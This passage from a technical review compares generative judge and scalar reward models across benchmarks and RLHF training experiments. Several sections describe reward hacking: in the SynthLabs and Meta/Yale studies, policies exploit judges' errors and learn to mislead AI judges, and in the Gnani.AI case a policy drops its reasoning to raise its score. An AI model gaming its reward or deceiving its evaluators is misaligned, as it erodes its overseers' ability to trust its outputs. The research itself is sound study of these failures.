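| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 66.6% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 61.6% | 72.0% |

Razin and colleagues trace the implicit model's weakness to its reliance on surface wording. DPO raises the probability of particular words, so an answer with the same meaning in different words may become no more likely, or even less likely. In a small demonstration, they trained models to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement and then reworded both. The implicit models chose correctly about 2% of the time, while the scalar and yes/no models were always right.

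Surface wording therefore does not explain why a scalar model would generalize worse than a judge. Replying in words is not enough to give an advantage either, since the yes/no model, which reads one answer at a time, did no better than the scalar model on mathematics and code. PairRM reads both answers together but replies in numbers, and it scored lower than the answer-only judge on RewardBench. A judge may need to read both answers together and reply in words to generalize better. The evidence for this is thin, because SynthLabs trained on 61,000 pairs and Razin's team on 2,000.

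Another result from Razin's team makes the 2024 collapse of Bradley-Terry look less typical. After training on 1,000 pairs from the mathematics dataset RewardMATH, their scalar models scored 98.8% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, against 91.8% for the yes/no models. A scalar model can evidently generalize from one set of mathematical problems to a similar one, so the fall below 50% after training on UltraInteract may reflect a misleading pattern in that dataset as much as a weakness of scalar models. On chat and code, though, the mathematics-trained scalar models averaged 50.5%, no better than guessing, and the yes/no models averaged only 56.3%.

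### Stronger scalar models and harder tests

Training data can matter more than the choice between a judge and a scalar model. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model from the same Llama 3.1 8B family, scores 92.5% on RewardBench, ten points above SynthLabs' best judge. Its developers used different preference data, which RewardBench may resemble more than it does UltraFeedback. Still, a developer who wanted a high RewardBench score would have gained more from better preference pairs than from switching to GenRM.

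A judge that scores high on RewardBench may not do well on harder tests. RM-Bench tests whether judges can detect small errors and resist attractive style, and its ranking is very different. The scores below come from *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the judge BR-RM. BR-RM picks a few criteria that matter for the case, notes possible problems, and then rereads the answers with those problems in mind before giving a verdict.

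| Model | Type | Size | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM | Scalar | 70B | 95.1% | 70.9% |
| J1 | Reasoning judge | 70B | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Skywork-Reward | Scalar | 8B | 92.5% | 70.1% |
| BR-RM | Reasoning judge | 8B | 91.0% | 85.0% |
| BR-RM | Reasoning judge | 14B | 92.1% | 85.9% |

At both 8B and 70B, the scalar model is slightly ahead on RewardBench, but the reasoning judge is 12 to 15 points ahead on RM-Bench. The models differ in training data, and the 8B pair also differ in base model, so the table cannot show how much of the gap is due to reasoning. The pattern still fits a narrower version of the 2024 claim, that reasoning helps most when the better answer does not look better.

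Reasoning does not automatically make a judge more accurate. JudgeLRM, a 7B reasoning judge in the same comparison, scores 64.7% on RM-Bench, below the 8B scalar model. Reasoning is also slow. Jiao and colleagues measured 9.5 seconds per comparison for their 8B judge and 0.25 seconds for the 70B scalar model on the same hardware.

Generative judges compare less favourably with scalar models on long answers. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 reward models on answers averaging about 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For most tasks, the model had to pick the best of four answers. AI judges supplied the labels, except in mathematics, where the label depended on whether the solution was correct. The top scalar model, with only 3B parameters, scored 74.9% overall, practically tied with the top generative model, GPT-4.1, at 74.6%, but scalar models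 took most of the places below them.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.2% on mathematics, while the best scalar model scored 78.7%. Huang and colleagues conclude that generative models are better at judging reasoning. Their table supports this less firmly than they suggest, since only two of its six generative models beat the best scalar model. All six are general-purpose models, so their scores provide little evidence about what training a judge on preferences adds.

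Huang's team gave three trained judges the best-of-four task, where guessing would score 25%. They scored 51.6%, 57.3% and 25.1%. The scores were low largely because the judges often failed to answer in a valid format, and the weakest gave an invalid response 69% of the time. These judges had learned to choose between two answers, and the skill did not carry over to four. A developer could avoid the problem by running a series of two-way comparisons, but the results show that a judge can generalize to new topics and still fail on a new format.

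Huang's team also trained both types of model on the same 30,000 pairs, divided into four groups by answer length. The scalar models did about equally well whichever group they trained on, while the judges tended to do better after training on longer answers. This suggests that scalar models generalize better across answer lengths, whereas the 2024 finding was that judges generalize better across subjects. SynthLabs did not report results by answer length, so both findings can be true.

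### People who want different things

Mahan and colleagues also suggest that a generative model might serve groups with conflicting views better than a single score can, because it could represent the reasons behind their different preferences. They leave this idea for future work.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) offers a partial test. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles and then a request to suit each one. In a task about defining armed robbery, for example, a short, formal answer went with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one went with a request for an explanation to use with teenagers. A good reward model should rank a different answer first when the request changes.

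The best scalar model, with 8B parameters, picked the right answer in 70.0% of two-way comparisons. The best generative result in the main comparison was 66.8%, from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Qwen is a general chat model, so Zhou and Li's result does not show that scalar models beat judges trained on preferences. Qwen's accuracy also ranged from 43.8% to 66.8% across four methods of getting a score from it.

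RMGAP shows that a scalar model can adapt to different preferences when the request states them, because its score depends on the prompt as well as the answer. If two people send the same request but want different answers, a scalar model cannot satisfy both, and neither can a judge that sees only the request and the two answers. The judge would need information about the person asking, which a developer could also give to a scalar model.

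## Using the trained judge as the reward for another model

Mahan and colleagues measured how often their judges agreed with labels, but they did not use those judges to train a policy. *Generative Reward Models* therefore left open whether GenRM can provide a useful reward for training another model. It also left to future work the problem of "reward hacking", in which a policy exploits a reward model's errors to earn high scores with poor answers.

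High accuracy on a fixed set of pairs does not rule this out. As a policy trains, its answers become less like those the judge learned from and more like those it overrates. A few errors that a policy can easily exploit may do more harm than many scattered ones.

### SynthLabs' experiment with short stories

In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues tested trained judges as rewards, using Qwen3 models throughout. They first trained a reference evaluator, whose preferences they treated as the ground truth. It was a 32B answer-only judge trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the preferred story was the one with more votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The reference evaluator then labelled about 21,800 more pairs, which they used to train smaller judges of 0.6B to 14B. They trained the answer-only judges with supervised fine-tuning and the reasoning judges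 with GRPO. At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the reference evaluator more often.

The researchers then used the judges to train policies of 0.6B to 8B parameters to write stories, using online DPO. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, but here the current policy generated two new stories for each prompt. The judge compared them in both orders, and the researchers discarded the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out.

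The researchers sampled the policy's stories every 10 steps. The reference evaluator compared samples from different policies and stages of training, which gave each one an Elo rating. Elo is the Bradley-Terry formula on the chess scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The table shows how far the best rating with an answer-only judge exceeded the best rating with a reasoning judge.

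| Policy | Judge | Lead of answer-only judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The policy trained with the answer-only judge was rated higher in seven of the eight settings. Its average lead of 126 points means the reference evaluator would prefer its story about 67% of the time. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, losing 130 points on average, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges. The intervals account only for uncertainty from sampling comparisons. Each setting had one training run per judge, so the variation between runs is unknown.

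### When a more accurate judge is a worse reward

Reward hacking appeared in one run, in which a 4B policy trained with a 4B reasoning judge reached its best reference rating, 803, at step 320. By step 460, its own judge's rating had risen by 163 points, while the reference rating had fallen to 501. A policy trained with an untrained reasoning judge had a reference rating of 542 by then.

Training the judge raised the best rating a policy reached from 542 to 803 with reasoning judges and from 476 to 961 with answer-only judges. Some of that gain arose because the trained judges had learned from the reference evaluator's own labels.

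Higher accuracy also did not always make a judge more useful as a reward within a single training run. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B reasoning judge at seven points during training, as its agreement with the reference evaluator rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. The checkpoint with 79.2% agreement trained a better policy than the final one.

The arithmetic of DPO suggests how this can happen. Let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the better story's log-probability relative to the worse story's. A correct label gives a loss of −log σ(βΔ) and a wrong label gives −log σ(−βΔ). The difference is

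−log σ(−βΔ) + log σ(βΔ) = βΔ

How a wrong label changes the policy's weights therefore depends on how those weights affect Δ for that pair. Two judges with the same error rate can push a policy in different directions if they mislabel different pairs. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not measure it.

Increasing the judge's size made it a better reward, even when it was already larger than the policy. For a 4B policy, the average of the five best ratings rose from 1467 with a 4B answer-only judge to 1513 with an 8B one and 1630 with a 14B one. The trend was less steady for reasoning judges, where the 8B judge (1488) did slightly better than the 14B one (1437).

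A weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model also helped, although that penalty exists to limit reward hacking. With an answer-only judge, the best reference rating was below 400 when the penalty's weight, β, was 0.1 and above 1,100 when it was 0.002, the smallest value the team tried.

### How much the ratings prove

The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format, so the experiment cannot show that reasoning itself caused the harm. GRPO may produce judges that are easier to exploit, whether or not they reason.

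The bigger problem is that the reference evaluator is a Qwen3 answer-only judge. Raychev and colleagues checked its ratings by having Qwen3 235B compare the best stories from two of the settings. It preferred the answer-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, which the team calls inconclusive. But the Elo leads in those two settings, 135 and 269 points, imply about 60 wins in 80. The second model used different criteria and gave one verdict per pair, so the two results need not match exactly. Even so, the advantage looks much smaller when measured with a model that did not supply the training labels.

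A high rating did not mean varied writing either. With a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only snapshot began with the same line. A judge that is given two stories at a time cannot detect that nearly all the others start the same way.

### A study with the opposite result

Seven months earlier, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale had found that it was the answer-only judges that led to reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used a similar design, in which small judges learn from a reference evaluator that later rates the policies. The reference evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI.

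| | SynthLabs | Meta and Yale |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Short stories | General instructions |
| Reference evaluator | Qwen3 32B, gives its verdict directly | gpt-oss-120b, reasons first |
| Judges | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Qwen3, 1.7B to 14B |
| Judge's output | The better of two answers | A score from 0 to 9 for one answer; pairs in a smaller test |
| Training of reasoning judges | GRPO on the reference evaluator's verdicts | Imitation of the reference evaluator's reasoning, then GRPO |
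| Policies | Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 4B |
| Policy training | Online DPO, about 460 steps | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps |
| Judge with the higher-rated policies | Answer-only, in 7 of 8 settings | Reasoning |

Most policies trained with answer-only judges eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge, while gpt-oss-120b, the reference evaluator, rated them lower and lower. Larger answer-only judges only delayed this decline. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent it, nor did giving the judge a checklist written by gpt-oss-120b. Policies trained with 4B and 8B reasoning judges kept getting higher ratings from the reference evaluator. The smaller test with pairs had the same outcome, so the judge's output format does not explain the disagreement with SynthLabs.

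A judge's accuracy was again a poor predictor of how well it would train a policy. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference evaluator, the 14B answer-only judge scored 87.8 and the 4B reasoning judge scored 85.9, but the reference evaluator rated the policy trained with the 4B judge far higher.

Liu and colleagues report that the high-scoring policies earned their ratings by misleading AI judges, including gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, rather than by giving better answers. Their reasoning judges were therefore better rewards only when measured by the reference evaluator.

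In both studies, the winning judge worked the same way as the reference evaluator. Answer-only judges won in SynthLabs' study, where the reference evaluator gave direct verdicts, and reasoning judges won in the Meta and Yale study, where it reasoned first. One hypothesis is that a judge that works like the reference evaluator makes the same mistakes, so a policy that exploits those mistakes would score well with both.

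This would explain why the two studies disagree, why SynthLabs' answer-only advantage shrank when another model judged the stories, and how misleading text could earn high reference ratings. Raychev and colleagues also suggest that, on unfamiliar stories, their judges and reference evaluator may both revert to the preferences they had before training, and that these may be more alike when both are answer-only models.

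A shared format cannot be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges by GRPO alone, without imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. A 4B judge trained this way scored 85.1 for agreement, almost the same as the standard version's 85.9, but policies trained with it showed the same reward hacking as those trained with answer-only judges. Learning the reference evaluator's reasoning may matter more than reasoning in general. The misleading text also worked on GPT-4.1, which complicates this explanation because no judge had learned from that model.

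SynthLabs also trained its reasoning judges with GRPO alone, so the two studies agree that this kind of judge makes a poor reward. They disagree about answer-only judges, and the length of training might explain some of the difference. SynthLabs stopped at about 460 steps, and a longer run might have exposed more reward hacking.

### Turning verdicts into rewards

Online DPO avoids numerical rewards, but many developers train policies with algorithms such as GRPO, which need a number for each answer. The 2024 proposal was to use the log-odds of the judge's verdict against a reference answer. This works badly when the judge reasons in writing, because the reasoning has usually determined the verdict before the judge states it.

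Suppose one answer is slightly better than the reference answer and another is much better. An answer-only judge might give them winning probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, which become rewards of

log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20

A reasoning judge writes that each answer beats the reference and then gives the matching letter with near certainty, say 0.999 and 0.9999. The rewards become

log(0.999 / 0.001) = 6.91

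log(0.9999 / 0.0001) = 9.21

The gap of 2.3 now comes from a difference of 0.0009 in the probability of a letter, which may have nothing to do with quality. An answer slightly worse than the reference might get a probability of 0.001 and a reward of −6.91, almost 14 below the reward for an answer barely better than the reference. Using the probability itself as the reward avoids the extreme values, but then both good answers get almost 1 and the policy cannot learn which is better.

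Mahan and colleagues' other option is to use the share of votes over repeated judgments, which would restore some gradation to the reward. If 24 of 32 votes favour an answer, its reward is log 3, or 1.10. But the judge would have to write 32 comparisons for each reward, and a unanimous vote would still give an infinite reward.

In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the GRAM study, trained scalar models and reasoning judges on the same 40,500 human-labelled examples. The judges were clearly better at ranking pairs of answers. But when the team used the judges' verdict probabilities as rewards, the resulting policies were only slightly better than those trained with the scalar models.

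Their remedy is to reward an answer for the number of comparisons it wins. In one version, the answers in a GRPO group compete with each other. If four answers win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, GRPO's rescaling turns these into +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If the reward were the judge's probability that an answer beats a reference answer, and three answers scored near 1 and the fourth near 0, the first three would all receive +0.58. In the other version, each answer competes against a fixed set of answers from the starting model, called "anchors".

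The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B policies trained with 8B reward models. AI judges scored the first three benchmarks, while MATH-500 has checkable answers.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Scalar model's score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Verdict probability, with reasoning | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
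| Verdict probability, without reasoning | 35.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 | 43.6 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Wins against 8 anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| Wins against 8 anchors, 8 votes each | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

Counting wins beat both probability methods on every benchmark. The MATH-500 gain is especially useful evidence because a policy cannot raise that score by misleading a judge. Near-certain verdicts do not fully explain the gap, since removing the reasoning changed the results little even though it should have made the probabilities more graded. The comparison also lacks a scalar model with its scores converted into ranks, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires a judge.

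If the judge ranks a group of four answers consistently, they always get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, however close they are. Win counts within such a group therefore don't reflect how much better one answer is than another, contrary to what Wang and colleagues argue. Anchors can capture the size of a gap because a much better answer beats more of them, which may be why they did slightly better. At this scale they require more comparisons, since comparing eight answers with eight anchors takes 64, while comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28.

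Ranking does not stop reward hacking either. In their test with pairs, Liu and colleagues also rewarded each answer for its share of wins within the group. Training with the answer-only judge still led to reward hacking, and the policy trained with the reasoning judge still learned to mislead.

### Joining written reasoning to a scalar score

LatentRM, described in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026), produces graded rewards in another way. A language model first writes an evaluation of the candidate answers. A scalar model then reads the prompt, the answers and the evaluation, and gives each answer a number.

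The evaluation writer and the scalar model that scores the answers train together. The scalar model learns from labelled rankings, using a Bradley-Terry loss extended to more than two answers. The writer's reward is the log-probability that the scalar model assigns to the correct ranking given the evaluation, so the writer learns to produce evaluations that help the scalar model rank answers correctly. If one evaluation leads to a probability of 0.9 and another to 0.6, their rewards are −0.11 and −0.51, whereas a right-or-wrong reward could treat them as equally good.

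Lee and colleagues compared LatentRM with a scalar model, a reasoning judge that writes its scores as text, and a hybrid whose two parts have separate objectives. All four started from Qwen3 4B and used the same training data. They then trained a policy for 100 steps of GRPO with each model as the reward, and another AI judge compared the policies' answers, adjusting for length.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness | LatentRM policy's win rate against this model's policy |
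|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 75.7% | 65.8% | 58.5% |
| Reasoning judge | 81.3% | 64.0% | 51.5% |
| Hybrid with separate goals | 81.7% | 71.9% | 52.0% |
| LatentRM | 82.8% | 72.1% | – |

The policy trained with LatentRM clearly beat the one trained with the scalar model. Its leads over the other two are small enough to be chance, particularly since each method had only one training run. The LatentRM policy won only 56.9% of comparisons with the untrained policy, which suggests that training with the scalar model made the policy worse.

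The reasoning judge was the more useful reward, although the scalar model had ranked familiar data more accurately. Accuracy on familiar data thus again predicted usefulness poorly. RM-Bench scores ranked the two models in order of usefulness here, but PPE Correctness scores did not.

### What a policy loses when the judge is satisfied

A judge used as a reward can also improve some skills and harm others. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Indian company Gnani.AI trained a 26B reasoning judge on preferences in four Indian languages and used it to train a 30B policy. The judge scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, ahead of a 235B model at 87.3%. With the judge as its reward, the policy gained 13.2 points on a coding benchmark and 8.8 on a test of general knowledge.

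The same policy lost 24 to 38 points on tasks that require a short answer copied from a passage. It usually found the answer but put it inside a sentence. When asked to translate into English, it often copied the original text, and the share of translations in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%.

The judge never received the policy's reasoning, which drifted in length, so Raj and colleagues added a bonus for keeping it short. The policy then stopped reasoning altogether, and its score from the judge went up. They replaced the bonus with a penalty that applied only above a generous length limit.

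Other researchers found that AI judges sometimes reward answers with no real content, and that retraining a judge on examples of such answers reduced the problem. Gnani.AI instead trained the policy to match the word probabilities of its earlier version. This recovered 81% of the losses and kept most of the gains in coding and mathematics, although some instruction-following scores fell by about two points.
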